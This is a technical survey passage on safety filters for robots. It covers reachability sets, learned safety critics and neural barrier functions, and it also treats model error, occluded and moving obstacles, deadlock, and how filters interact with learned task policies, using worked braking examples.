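Weekly and Bayen compute a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the disturbance can force a failure within a horizon T. States outside the tube are guaranteed safe only up to T. They suggest using these states as the terminal safe set of a predictive safety filter, but this ensures safety for all time only if T is long enough for the computed values to stop changing. On the small grid, if the solver stopped after one round, the terminal set would still include the robot at 3 metres and 4 m/s.

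### What a wrong label does

A neural network can replace the grid, storing a few thousand or million parameters instead of one value per cell, but it will be wrong in places. If it labels a safe state unsafe, the filter intervenes unnecessarily, whereas labelling an unsafe state safe can lead the filter to admit a state with no safe continuation. Suppose a network overestimates V by half a metre for the wall robot. At 4 m/s, the filter then accepts a distance of 3.5 metres, from which even full braking ends in a collision at 1.4 m/s.

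If the error is never more than ε, every state with a learned value of at least ε is in the kernel, but the robot may still choose an action that takes it out. The best action leads to a state with a true value of at least 0, and so a learned value of at least −ε. Another action can lead to a state with the same learned value but a true value as low as −2ε. With an error of half a metre, choosing the action with the highest learned value could therefore take the robot from a safe state to one where it stops a metre too late.

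### Safety critics

A safety critic is a network that estimates how dangerous an action is in a given state. In the simplest version, the training signal is 1 when the robot enters the failure set and 0 otherwise, and the critic learns to predict the risk of a later failure. Hsu and colleagues report that such critics tend to learn slowly because the signal is sparse. These critics also learn only from failures, so training needs a good simulator or records of past accidents.

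Discounting also makes distant failures count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, a failure 200 steps away counts only 13% as much as an immediate one. At ten steps a second, 200 steps is 20 seconds, which is how long the hospital robot could retreat from the stretcher before it was hit. A critic trained this way may assign similar values to a retreat that ends in a collision and one that stays safe.

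In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) cancel the discount by multiplying the penalty for a failure at step t by 1/γᵗ. The agent also earns a small positive reward at every safe step. With an exact critic, all safe states then have positive values and all states where failure is unavoidable have negative values, so a threshold of zero separates them. The penalty would grow without limit in an endless run, so training episodes stop after a fixed time, and failures that would have happened later are not penalized.

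Their first test closely resembles the wall robot. A simulated vehicle moves along a line between two limits and can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². At a threshold of zero, the learned safe set lay entirely inside the exact one. Their second test simulated a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. For this car they used a threshold of 67.38, found by a parameter search. The filtered car had no violations in 100 test episodes and earned the highest reward of the methods with no violations.

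Sue and colleagues acknowledge that the filter loses its guarantee when the critic is imperfect. Raising the threshold makes the filter more cautious, but some states from which failure is unavoidable may still score above a threshold chosen by trial and error.

### Learning the recursion from recorded data

A network can also learn the recursion itself. The margin g measures how close each state came to failure, so the network can learn from near misses as well as failures. *Agile But Safe* (2024), an earlier demonstration on a four-legged robot, used the output of a learned value network to trigger the switch to a recovery policy.

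Wang and Zhang, whose theorem shows that the finite-horizon viable sets shrink to the kernel, turn that result into a training method, Monotone Viability Learning. It needs no model and no new experiments, only recorded transitions from one state to the next. The first set contains every state without a violation. Each further round

1. marks a recorded transition as good if it caused no violation and ended in the previous set
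2. trains a network to estimate, for each state, the probability that the recorded behaviour leads to a good transition
3. removes states in which this probability is below a threshold, 0.1 in their experiments
4. keeps any state from which a recording shows enough consecutive safe steps.

The threshold matters because one safe action is enough to make a state viable. If the recorded drivers braked in just 5% of the cases where braking was the only safe action, the method discards a viable state.

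Wang and Zhang prove that, for deterministic motion, the sets shrink to a subset of the true kernel if the network never overestimates the probability by as much as the threshold, 0.1. A state with no way into the previous set has a true probability of zero, so its estimate stays below the threshold and the method removes the state. The bound on overestimation must hold at every state still in the set, including those far from any recording, and test data alone cannot establish that.

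The errors were measured against a fine grid calculation for a simulated car that drives at constant speed around a circular obstacle. Of the two comparison methods, FVI uses the car's known dynamics, while FISOR learns a discounted value from the same 200,000 recorded transitions.

| Method | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
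| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

Wang and Zhang rank their method first because its set overlaps most with the reference. For a safety filter, the first column matters more, and FISOR did best there but blocked one safe state in 18. At 0.42%, about one unsafe state in 240 would pass. Training stopped after 20 to 23 rounds, or 2.0 to 2.3 seconds of driving, so some of these states may fail only later. Others are probably network errors.

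The method also met the cost limit on all 17 tasks of a benchmark with simulated robots and cars. The average cost was 3% to 4% of the limit, so violations were rare but did occur. The fallback may be one cause. When the proposed action fails the check, the system compares ten candidates and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost, even if that action also fails the check.

### Training a filter inside a learned model

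Recorded data may not cover the places where a new policy wants to go. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, let the filter and the data grow together. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train several models of the robot's motion on the data collected so far.
2. Treat the predictions as reliable only where the models agree.
3. Train a filter, entirely in simulation, to avoid both failures and unreliable regions.
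4. Run the task policy behind this filter in the real environment and add the new data.

As data accumulates, the reliable region grows and the filter becomes less restrictive.

The filter's network outputs a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. Suppose the wall robot's action runs from −1, full braking, to 1, full acceleration. An output of −0.75 allows only actions of −0.5 or below, so the robot must brake with at least half its strength. An output near zero allows almost every action. Training rewards the network for avoiding failure and penalises large outputs, which keeps the filter from braking all the time.

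Eisele and colleagues try to find a finite-horizon viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They use a finite horizon because the noise they consider is unbounded. Like any finite-horizon set, the kernel can include states from which failure is eventually unavoidable.

They also derive a lower limit on the expected time to failure. The filter earns 1 for every step in the safe and reliable region and −1/(1 − γ) when it leaves. If Q is the expected discounted total of these rewards, then

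expected time to failure ≥ log_γ( (1 − Q(1 − γ)) / 2 ).

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible Q is 100. A Q of 90 guarantees an average of at least 298 steps, and a Q of 99 at least 527. At ten steps a second, both are less than a minute. These are bounds on the average, so some runs may fail much sooner. The guarantee also requires the true Q, but the training algorithm only estimates it in a learned model.

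In tests on two simulated machines, the method cut failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with three other learning methods. The first task was to move a cart with an upright pole to a goal, and the method failed at most once in each of ten training runs. The second machine was a walking robot with 17 state variables, far too many for a grid-based method. There, the reliable region grew more slowly and performance levelled off, which Eisele and colleagues count as a limitation. Having fewer failures in training is useful when learning on a real machine, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on failures after training.

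### Neural barriers for moving obstacles

A neural barrier function is a network that replaces h in a one-step filter. In *CN-CBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) train one on the results of a grid calculation. They avoid the curse of dimensionality by considering one pedestrian at a time, so the grid needs only four variables: the pedestrian's relative position (two numbers), relative heading and speed. The grid has 1.28 million cells and takes about 10 seconds to compute. Training a network with 4,837 parameters to reproduce the results takes another five and a half minutes.

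The network learns only the difference between the plain distance ℓ and the safety value:

h(z) = ℓ(z) − r(z), with r(z) ≥ 0.

The output layer is built so that r is never negative, so h can never label a collision as safe. The idea comes from *ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025), in which a large network reads each new map of the surroundings and sets the parameters of a small network that the filter can query quickly. In both versions, this constraint on r rules out only states that have already failed. If r is too small, a robot that is still clear of the pedestrian but can no longer avoid a collision gets a positive h and passes the filter.

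With several pedestrians, the filter combines the separate values h₁, …, h_M into

h = −(1/β)·ln( e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M) ),

a smooth function that is never larger than the smallest of them. With their setting of β = 4, fifteen equally dangerous pedestrians lower h by 0.68 metres.

This caution does not cover every combination. A robot between two people may be able to avoid either one by moving toward the other, yet have no way to avoid both. Even if the network has learned the pairwise values perfectly, each of them can be well above zero in this situation, and so can the combined value. Derajić and colleagues suspect this gap between pairwise and joint safety is the main reason their success rate falls as the crowd gets denser.

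Derajić and colleagues ran 100 simulated scenarios for each crowd size, with up to 15 pedestrians for a ground robot and 20 for a quadrotor. The pedestrians ignored the robot. The filter raised the success rate by up to 18% over the strongest comparison method without making routes noticeably longer. In a flight with a small quadrotor among five other drones, it prevented a collision that two hand-designed barriers did not. On a real delivery robot, the learned value dipped slightly below zero, but an added buffer around the obstacles prevented contact. The researchers state that their design does not certify the barrier condition.

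### Staying close to the data

If no grid calculation is available, a neural network can learn the barrier function h from recorded runs whose states are labelled safe or unsafe. When the filter then changes the robot's actions, the robot can reach states that are not in the recordings, where the network's output is unreliable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) adds a training term to reduce this risk. The usual terms push h above zero on safe states and below zero on unsafe ones, and enforce the barrier condition along safe recordings. The new term lowers h at the states that random actions are predicted to lead to, so the filter tends to keep the robot in states like those in the recordings.

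In one test, a simulated robot had to steer around an obstacle using only overhead images. The table gives the share of runs with a collision and, in brackets, the share that reached the goal.

| Task policy | No filter | Ordinary neural barrier | Conservative neural barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates all recorded runs | 36% (98%) | 6% (68%) | 0% (86%) |
| Imitates only the safe runs | 22% (92%) | 16% (78%) | 0% (94%) |
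| Hand-designed controller | Not given | 20% (34%) | 4% (58%) |

An unreliable filter can also make a robot less safe. On a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, the ordinary barrier raised the average penalty for violations from 1.49 to 2.34, while the conservative one lowered it to 0.59.

The navigation test barely tests doomed states, because the robot controls its velocity directly and can stop at once. When a robot has momentum, doomed states can be mislabelled as safe. The wall robot at 3 metres and 4 m/s has not failed yet, so a person labelling the recording by distance would mark it safe, and only the barrier condition could correct the mistake. Tabbara and Sibai give no formal guarantee for their filter.

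### Bounding the error in advance

One way to restore a guarantee is to test the learned set before deployment. An engineer draws N states at random from those that the network labels safe, and simulates the learned fallback from each until it reaches a terminal safe set or fails. If none of the N runs fails, then with confidence 1 − β the share of bad states is at most

1 − β^(1/N).

For 3,000 runs and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.1%. It applies only to the fallback that the engineer tested, in the simulator, from states drawn in the same way. A task policy that keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set will visit the bad states far more often than a random draw does. The 0.42% that Wang and Zhang measured also depends on their sample, half of which they drew from around the obstacle.

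Tabbara and Sibai describe how to make the training data match the states the robot meets in use. The engineer runs the filter, labels the states the robot visits, retrains the filter and repeats until nothing changes. Standard statistical bounds then apply. The procedure requires many new runs with an unfinished filter, some of them probably unsafe, and the argument does not apply to a filter trained only on old recordings.

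Checking the barrier condition at sampled states can prove that it holds at every state in a region. Suppose the condition holds with a margin m at each sample, the quantity it tests changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state in the region is within δ of a sample. The condition then holds throughout the region if m is greater than L·δ. But the samples have to fill the region densely, so the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space (the curse of dimensionality).

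### Checking the learned fallback at runtime

A filter can avoid relying on the learned labels by simulating the learned fallback in every cycle, as a model predictive shield does. The robot with the half-metre error would fail this test at 3.5 metres, because the simulated braking ends in the wall. As with any shield, a badly trained fallback only makes the filter stricter. Hsu and colleagues note that with the best possible fallback and the kernel as the terminal set, such a filter becomes the perfect filter, so better training gives the task policy more freedom.

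The check covers one fallback from one state, and its reliability depends on the model used in the simulation. The wall robot's model is a formula we can verify, but the only model of Eisele and colleagues' walking robot came from the same data as the filter, so a simulation could have the same errors as the filter.

If the model has a known range of error, simulating a single path is not enough to show that a state is safe. Hsu and colleagues describe a check that uses the forward-reachable set, which contains every state the robot might reach under any allowed disturbance. The whole set must end inside the terminal safe set without touching the failure set on the way. On the slippery floor, the robot needs between 4 and 6 metres to stop from 4 m/s under full braking. At 5 metres from the wall, a simulation without slip passes, but part of the reachable set lies beyond the wall, so the filter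 must reject the state.

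## Allowing for model error, limited sensing and moving people

A filter certifies a state as safe for the robot in its model. If the real robot brakes later or more weakly than the model, or its map leaves out a person, then by the time the filter first intervenes, the robot may have no safe continuation.

### Late and weak brakes

A braking command takes effect only after the sensor has finished its scan, the computer has processed it and the motors have responded. Suppose this takes one control period of 0.1 seconds. At 4 m/s the wall robot travels 0.4 metres in that time, so it needs 4.4 metres to stop instead of 4. A filter that ignores the delay commands braking only when the robot is 4 metres from the wall, and the robot hits the wall at 1.3 m/s. At 1 m/s the delay adds 10 centimetres to a stopping distance of 25 centimetres, which is a larger proportion than at 4 m/s.

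To account for the delay before a new command takes effect, the filter can simulate the commands it has already sent up to that moment, then check whether the fallback works from there. If the delay varies, the filter has to allow for the longest one.

Weaker braking has a similar effect. On a slightly slippery floor, the robot might brake at 1.6 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². Its stopping distance from 4 m/s grows from 4 metres to 5, so if it starts braking 4 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at 1.8 m/s. The table combines weaker braking with the 0.1-second delay.

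| Actual braking | Distance needed from 4 m/s | Impact speed if the filter intervenes at 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 4.4 m | 1.3 m/s |
| 1.6 m/s² | 5.4 m | 2.1 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 8.4 m | 3.0 m/s |

The designer can base the check on the weakest braking available anywhere on the floor, but the robot must then drive more slowly. With 5 metres of clear floor, the original model permits 4.5 m/s, while a filter that allows for the delay and for braking at 1 m/s² permits 3.1 m/s. Measuring grip while driving can't replace this worst-case assumption, because the filter detects a slippery patch only once the robot is on it, as in the black-ice simulation.

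An error in the robot's position also shifts the point where it stops. Taş and colleagues' model of full braking adds the variance of the position error to that of the braking distance. In the earlier example, the braking distance at 4 m/s had a standard deviation of 45 centimetres. A position error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres raises the standard deviation of the stopping point to only 46 centimetres, so better knowledge of the brakes would help this robot far more than better localisation.

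### Checking every state the robot might reach

A simulation with one value for the brakes and one for the delay follows a single path. To cover the other possible values, the filter has to check the whole forward-reachable set, meaning every state the robot might reach. If the wall robot brakes at 1.6 to 2 m/s² after a delay of up to 0.1 seconds, it stops between 4 and 5.4 metres ahead, so the wall has to be more than 5.4 metres away.

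Constraint tightening does this with less computation. The filter still predicts a single path, but it moves the constraints inwards by the largest possible error. For the robot at 4 m/s, the filter would require 1.4 metres between the predicted stopping point and the wall. At 1 m/s the possible stopping points span only 16 centimetres, so a fixed margin of 1.4 metres would keep a slow robot out of many places where it could drive safely. A margin that depends on speed avoids this.

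The margin can also be smaller if a controller keeps correcting the robot's drift from the predicted path. *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments* (Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and Tomlin, 2018) uses a method called FaSTrack to limit this drift. Before the robot runs, the method computes a tracking controller and a bound on how far the robot can stray from its planned path under that controller, whichever path the planner chooses. The planner then enlarges the robot by this bound when checking for collisions.

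To keep the filter recursively feasible, its predictions must also be consistent over time. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, state that for moving obstacles, a later prediction for a given moment must not cover more space than an earlier one. Suppose a filter predicts that a person will be within 2 metres of their present position in two seconds. A second later, its new prediction for that same moment must lie inside the old circle. If the filter has meanwhile doubled its estimate of how fast the person can walk, the new prediction may cover the escape path on which its last approval relied.

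### Driving through an unmapped building

A robot without a map can still have an all-time guarantee if nothing around it moves. Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, treat all the space that the sensors have not yet covered as an obstacle. Let Fₛ be the free space that the robot sees at time s. The known free space at time t is everything it has seen to be free so far:

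Mₜ = the union of Fₛ for all s from 0 to t.

Suppose the filter approves an action only if the robot can afterwards stop inside Mₜ. The safety proof has three steps:

1. No real obstacle lies inside Mₜ, so the stopping path is clear.
2. Mₜ never shrinks, so the same path still lies inside the known free space at every later time.
3. The robot can therefore always carry out its last approved stop and then stay where it is.

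The robot must start in a clear region, which it does if it is at rest and touching nothing. After that, its sensor range limits its speed. With a range of 3 metres, braking at 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the wall robot may drive at up to 3.3 m/s towards space it has not seen.

Bajcsy and colleagues' method also covers vehicles that cannot stop. They use the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation to compute the set of states from which the vehicle can stay inside the known free space forever. This set grows with the map, so a filter that uses the old set while the computer works on the new one is just as safe, though more restrictive than necessary. They put the filter around a learned planner that steers a small wheeled robot from ordinary camera images.

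Fridovich-Keil and colleagues obtain a similar result for a vehicle that drives at constant speed and needs room to turn. Like the aeroplane in the cave, it can get trapped in a dead end, so their planner follows only paths from which the vehicle can reach either its goal or its starting point through known free space. If the world is static and sensing is correct, a path that is safe once stays safe.

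### Where the proof breaks

Step 2 fails as soon as something moves. A person may now be standing on floor that was clear when the robot last observed it, so the union of past observations can contain space that is no longer free. Treating hidden space as a fixed obstacle keeps the robot from hitting a box behind a shelf, but not a person who walks out from behind it. Step 1 fails if the sensors miss an object, such as a glass door, and the map records its position as free.

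A filter that uses only the current map therefore proves only that the robot could stop safely if the map were right and nothing moved from now on. Between map updates, the filter's constraints stay the same and the usual proof of recursive feasibility applies. But a new map can contain a new obstacle on the stored escape path, and the old proof does not establish that another path exists. In their theorem, Kim, Park and colleagues explicitly assume, but do not prove, that the robot is in a recoverable state after every update.

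*CIAO* (2020), which describes a motion planner for predictable surroundings, gives two conditions for extending the proof to moving obstacles. Obstacles must always stay within the space predicted for them. The space predicted for the end of the horizon must also contain all the space that obstacles will occupy later, so that the robot can stay in its final position indefinitely. The second condition may hold for a car parked on the hard shoulder, but it usually fails for a robot stopped in a busy warehouse aisle.

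Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SANDO* that their drone planner lacks this property. Each plan ends with the drone at rest and avoids every obstacle until then, provided the obstacles keep to a known speed limit. If the planner then fails to find a new plan, the drone hovers, and an obstacle may hit it. One alternative is to plan towards a fixed end time, but this does not suit a long mission of unknown duration. Another is to fly away from approaching obstacles, but this works only if the drone is faster than all of them and has open space around it, neither of which was true of the robot in the hospital corridor.

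For a ground robot, the designer can weaken the claim to passive safety, under which somebody walking into the stationary robot doesn't count as a failure. The filter then has to predict people's movements only until the robot has stopped.

### What may be behind the corner

Suppose a shelf hides a side aisle until the wall robot is 2 metres from the crossing, when a cart comes into view 1.5 metres from the robot's path, moving towards it at 3 m/s. The cart reaches the path in half a second. The robot is travelling at 4 m/s and hits the cart whether it holds its speed and arrives at the same time, or brakes as hard as it can and arrives less than a tenth of a second later. To stop before the crossing, it would have had to slow to 2.8 m/s before the cart came into view.

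A filter can require this by treating hidden space as though it were full of moving obstacles. In *OcclusionCBF*, the filter

1. encloses each hidden region in a polygon
2. expands the polygon over time at the greatest speed an obstacle could have, and adds a margin for the size of both bodies and for sensing errors
3. simulates a backup policy and checks that the robot stays outside the expanding polygons and ends in a terminal safe set
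4. finds the permitted action closest to the task policy's command.

*OA-MPC* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022) computes the same kind of expanding region for hidden pedestrians but builds it into the planner. When the check is a separate filter, it can work with any planner or learned policy.

Kim, Park and colleagues compared their filter with four planners and with a barrier filter that considers only visible obstacles. They simulated two robots with a top speed of 1 m/s and ran 100 scenarios for each robot at each level of crowding. In the most crowded scenarios, the new filter brought one robot to its goal in 86% of runs and the other in 70%, the best results of any method that did not relax its constraints. Its average computing time was at most 4.5 milliseconds per step. In a test with real robots, a wall hid an approaching vehicle. The filter that ignored hidden space reacted too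 late and the robot collided, while the new filter steered the robot away from the corner before the vehicle appeared.

The other 14% and 30% of runs ended in a collision or with no acceptable action. When its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that the robot always has an acceptable action and never hits a hidden obstacle that the prediction covers, so those conditions probably did not all hold in these runs. A map update may have left the robot in a state from which its backup no longer worked. The software also checks the simulated path only at discrete times, while the theorem requires the constraints to hold continuously.

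### Objects that the sensors misjudge

For each step of a planned path, *SANDO* blocks out a box around every obstacle it tracks. The box allows for the obstacle's estimated size, the distance the obstacle could travel by that step, the drone's size and a buffer for estimation errors, which was 30 centimetres in the flight tests. The box grows with each step. If an obstacle can move at 0.6 m/s, the box extends 30 centimetres further on each side after half a second than at the start, and 1.5 metres further after 2.5 seconds. A planner that used the 2.5-second box from the start would reject many safe paths.

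Kondo and colleagues also describe how each part of the box can be too small. A sensor usually sees only one face of an object, so a long cart seen from the front looks like a small cube. An obstacle may move faster than the assumed limit. The drone may also drift from its path, and the 30-centimetre buffer has to cover that drift as well as the errors in position and size.

The precautions for hidden space do not cover an obstacle that has just started to move, or that the software has not yet recognised as moving, because it is already on the map. The planner, however, does not yet allow for its motion. In one flight, the drone began to track an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before their closest approach. Over the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of the attempts to find a new plan failed, compared with 6.6% during the rest of the flight. The drone did not collide, and all 12 flights among moving obstacles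 ended safely. But in simulations where the planner relied on its own perception, some runs ended in collisions, mainly because of late detection.

A longer planning horizon does not help with late detection. The remedies are faster detection, lower speed, or a rule that treats every recently mapped object as one that might move.

### Worst-case or predicted behaviour

A robot that takes two seconds to stop has to allow for everywhere a person could be within two seconds. If people can walk at 1 m/s in any direction, that area is a circle 4 metres across, which is wider than most corridors. A filter that keeps the robot out of this circle won't let it past somebody standing by the wall. With several people nearby, the circles can cover every route and the robot stops moving, even though people would easily find a way through. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Driving more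 slowly reduces it, because at 1 m/s the wall robot stops in half a second and the circle is 1 metre across.

Predicting what people will probably do leaves the robot more room to move. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) sorted recorded driving into six modes, such as braking, turning left and using a roundabout. For each mode, it found the range of acceleration and turning that drivers used, then computed the states from which a collision would be unavoidable if the other driver stayed within that range. While the car drives, the filter predicts the other car's mode and looks up the matching set. If no mode fits, it uses a set that covers everything the other car could physically do.

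In simulations at a junction and a roundabout, this filter and one that always assumed the worst case both nearly eliminated approaches closer than a metre. With prediction, the car stayed closer to its planned path on average in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the car moved to the kerb to avoid the other car, and a separate kerb-avoidance controller then pushed it further off its route.

In these simulations, the other car always drove exactly as predicted, so they do not show what happens when a prediction is wrong. Li and colleagues give the probability of safety as the probability of the predicted path multiplied by the probability that the path belongs to the chosen mode. If these are 90% and 80%, the probability of safety is only 72%. The risk comes from unlikely actions. Suppose somebody stands half a metre to the side of the wall robot's path, and the filter approves the robot's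 state because it predicts that they will stay there. If they step into the path when the robot is 2 metres away and moving at 4 m/s, it can no longer stop in time.

A planner can combine the two approaches. Taş and colleagues' planner weights several possible manoeuvres while the intentions of other drivers are unclear, and keeps full braking available for the worst case. The prediction then affects how smoothly the car drives, but the emergency stop does not depend on it. Their constraint on the stop is still probabilistic, so a small chance of failure remains. A designer who wants a worst-case guarantee would have to apply the speed limits and distances of passive safety to the stop, and accept a slower robot.

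### Cautious agents that still collide

*The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* (Johnson, 2019) studies vehicles that block each other the way two people in a corridor do when they both step aside in the same direction, then both step back. Each vehicle keeps at least one stopping path that does not overlap with the space the others might need to stop, and brakes when it is about to lose that path. If they all calculate this correctly, they never collide, though they may brake and restart repeatedly without making progress.

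Repeated stopping and restarting can end in a collision if a vehicle underestimates the space it needs. Suppose two wall robots drive towards each other at 4 m/s and both brake when they are 8 metres apart, leaving each exactly its calculated stopping distance of 4 metres. A 0.1-second delay that neither has allowed for increases that distance to 4.4 metres, and they collide at a combined speed of about 2.5 m/s. Each restart brings the robots back to the limit of their stopping distance, where even a small error can cause a collision.

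Johnson's remedy is to restrict how a vehicle may drive as it approaches others. When the others are far away, the vehicle's normal limits on speed and acceleration apply. As the distance shrinks, the permitted actions move gradually towards those of an emergency stop. Johnson calls this "constraint tightening", but it works as a kind of damping. Constraint tightening in the earlier sense allows for a proven bound on the error.

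In the test, a person in a driving simulator held the accelerator down while the car approached a stationary cyclist, and a collision avoidance system braked. The system assumed 90% of the car's real peak braking, which should have been cautious, but the car's speed oscillated and it hit the cyclist because the simple braking model did not match the simulated car. Assuming 80% prevented the collision, but the car stayed fast until it was very close. With Johnson's method, the car could drive faster for most of the way and then slowed down earlier, about 25 metres before the cyclist. The test shows that the method can compensate for a poor braking model, but only one vehicle was moving, so it does not show how the method works when two robots react to each other.

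### Filtering from a laser scan

Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, built a filter for walking robots that uses only the robot's own sensors. In each cycle, the software

1. projects the LiDAR points onto a flat grid, leaving out the ground and the robot's own body
2. raises its confidence that a cell is occupied when points keep appearing there, and lowers it when they do not
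3. marks cells as occupied or free
4. computes a smooth function h that is zero on the surface of obstacles and positive in free space
5. plans a short series of velocities that limits how quickly h may fall
6. corrects the first of these velocities with a faster one-step barrier filter.

The function h is a solution of Poisson's equation, which also describes the shape of a stretched membrane under a load. Unlike a neural barrier, h needs no training, and the software can recompute it for each new map.

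The team tested the design by rolling a football towards a four-legged robot, ten times for each version of the filter. At 1 m/s, the planning stage and the one-step stage avoided every collision, whether used alone or together. At 1.25 m/s, only the combination did. Yamaguchi and colleagues think that the planning stage alone ran too slowly, and that the one-step stage alone neither planned ahead nor accounted for the robot's speed limits. The full system also avoided a dog and a walking person, and worked on a humanoid robot. Ten successes are encouraging, but at 95% confidence they are still compatible with a collision rate of one in four.

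The safety theorem covers the whole walking robot, although the filter treats it as a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. To account for the difference, the one-step filter adds a safety term to its barrier condition, and the theorem requires the leg controller to correct velocity errors quickly enough. The designers can deploy the filter without proving that the controller does so, by starting with cautious settings and adjusting them until the robot performs well. The guarantee then depends on an assumption that only the tests support.

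The guarantee also depends on the map. If the scanner misses an obstacle, h is positive where the obstacle is, and the filter may let the robot walk into it while satisfying every constraint. The confidence step makes the map less noisy but adds delay. Suppose the confidence in a cell starts at zero, approaches 1 exponentially at a rate of 10 per second, and has to reach 0.7 before the cell counts as occupied. That takes 0.12 seconds, and a ball rolling at 1.25 m/s travels 15 centimetres in that time.

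For moving obstacles, the planning stage compares the two latest versions of h and assumes h will keep changing at the same rate. This suits a ball rolling in a straight line. If a person turns round, the prediction is wrong until the next maps show the turn, and the theorem does not guarantee that the robot will still be able to get out of the way by then.

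## Fitting the filter to the learned policy

A valid filter keeps the robot safe whatever the policy outputs, but it can still leave the robot unable to do its job. Most task policies learn on a robot without a filter, so their training data doesn't show what happens when something else changes their commands. How much the robot gets done depends on how well the policy works with the filter.

### Chattering and unfamiliar situations

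A policy that learned without a filter may keep pushing at the edge of the safe set, which makes its actions chatter. Suppose a robot is driving along a shelf and its goal is on the other side. Ten times a second, the task policy proposes moving towards the shelf at 0.2 m/s. At the edge of the safe set, a switching filter rejects the proposal and its fallback moves the robot 2 centimetres away. The next proposal passes and the robot moves 2 centimetres back, so the sideways command changes direction every cycle.

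To measure chattering, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, add up the changes between successive commands:

√( Σ ‖(u(k) − u(k−1))/Δt‖² ).

In the example, each change is 0.4 m/s in 0.1 seconds, or 4 m/s², so 100 changes give 40 m/s². A filter that makes the smallest correction would hold the sideways speed at zero and score 0. The measure grows with the length of the run, so it is only suitable for comparing runs of equal length.

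A smoother filter can interfere less with the policy's actions, without any retraining. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tests this on a simulated car that a learned policy steers from camera images. Without a filter, the car had a safety rate of 41%. The better of two smooth barrier filters changed the policy's actions by 45% less on average than the corresponding switching filter, at a similar safety rate. But a smoother filter does not correct a policy that keeps heading for an obstacle.

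Corrections also take the robot to places missing from the training data. Suppose an arm learned to put things in a basket from demonstrations that all follow a straight line. If the filter pushes the arm 15 centimetres to one side, the camera images no longer resemble any in the demonstrations, and the policy's next action may be poor. The filter may have to correct that action too, which can take the arm even further from the data.

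### Standing still in front of a shelf

Suppose a robot that can move in any direction faces a shelf 6 metres wide, with its goal directly behind the middle. The task policy commands 1 m/s straight at the goal. The filter uses the distance d to the shelf as its barrier, with a gain of 1 per second, so it limits the forward speed to d metres per second. The smallest correction is to slow down, because adding sideways motion would change the command more without helping to meet the constraint. Starting 1 metre away, the robot slows down and after five seconds is almost stationary, less than a centimetre from the shelf. It is deadlocked, even though every correction was minimal and every state was safe.

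If the robot starts off-centre, the command has a sideways component, so the robot slides along the shelf until it is opposite the goal, where it still stops. If somebody pushes it to one side, it slides back. A round pillar is less of a problem, because it stops the robot only if the approach is exactly head-on. After the slightest push to one side, the same commands carry the robot around the pillar.

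Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, reduce the filter's preference for slowing down. Their robot steers like a car that can turn on the spot, and the filter minimises

κ(v − v_des)² + (ω − ω_task)²,

where v is the forward speed, v_des the desired speed, ω the turning rate and κ a weight. They set κ to 500, which makes slowing down expensive compared with turning. The barrier uses a point slightly ahead of the robot's centre, so that turning affects the distance to the obstacle immediately. If the obstacle is exactly head-on, however, turning moves that point sideways and at first leaves the distance unchanged. The filter then has to slow the robot down, however large κ is.

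A longer planning horizon does not solve the problem either. A predictive safety filter could find a route around the shelf, but its objective penalizes only the change to the first action, so it doesn't favor that route. Also penalizing future corrections, as Autenrieb and colleagues do, might help, because a robot stuck at a shelf needs correcting indefinitely. Their test had only spherical obstacles, so it doesn't show whether this would get a robot around a shelf.

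The most direct remedy is to detect outside the filter that the robot is not making progress. If the policy keeps commanding motion and the robot has hardly moved for several seconds, a planner can set a temporary goal at one end of the shelf. The planner must keep that goal until the robot has passed the end, or the robot will slide back. The filter still checks every action, so a badly chosen goal wastes time but does not cause a collision.

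### Adding the filter only at deployment

A team can add a filter to a finished policy without retraining it. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, did this for a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, using policies trained by reinforcement learning to reach a target without a map. On the real robot, the unfiltered policies reached the target in 72.7% of runs and collided in 24.9%. With the filter, they reached it in every run without colliding. These are averages over only ten trajectories, for the three best trained policies.

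Marzari and colleagues first use unsafe situations recorded during training to identify regions where the network tends to behave unsafely. Their filter then keeps the robot out of these regions. In simulation, it eliminated collisions and raised the success rate for all the policies tested, on both the wheeled robot and a boat. Some of the policies had been trained with strict collision penalties and had learned to stand still, sometimes even in open space. The filter also helped some stuck robots move again, but Marzari and colleagues stress that it cannot supply navigation skills the policy lacks.

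The barrier is based on distance, which suits a slow robot that reaches its commanded speed almost at once. The paper's argument for its safe set does not show that the motors can always keep the robot inside that set, so the evidence for safety is the collision rate. *NavRL* (2024) also reports only collision counts. Its safety shield consistently reduced a drone's collisions, particularly among moving obstacles.

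### Training behind the filter

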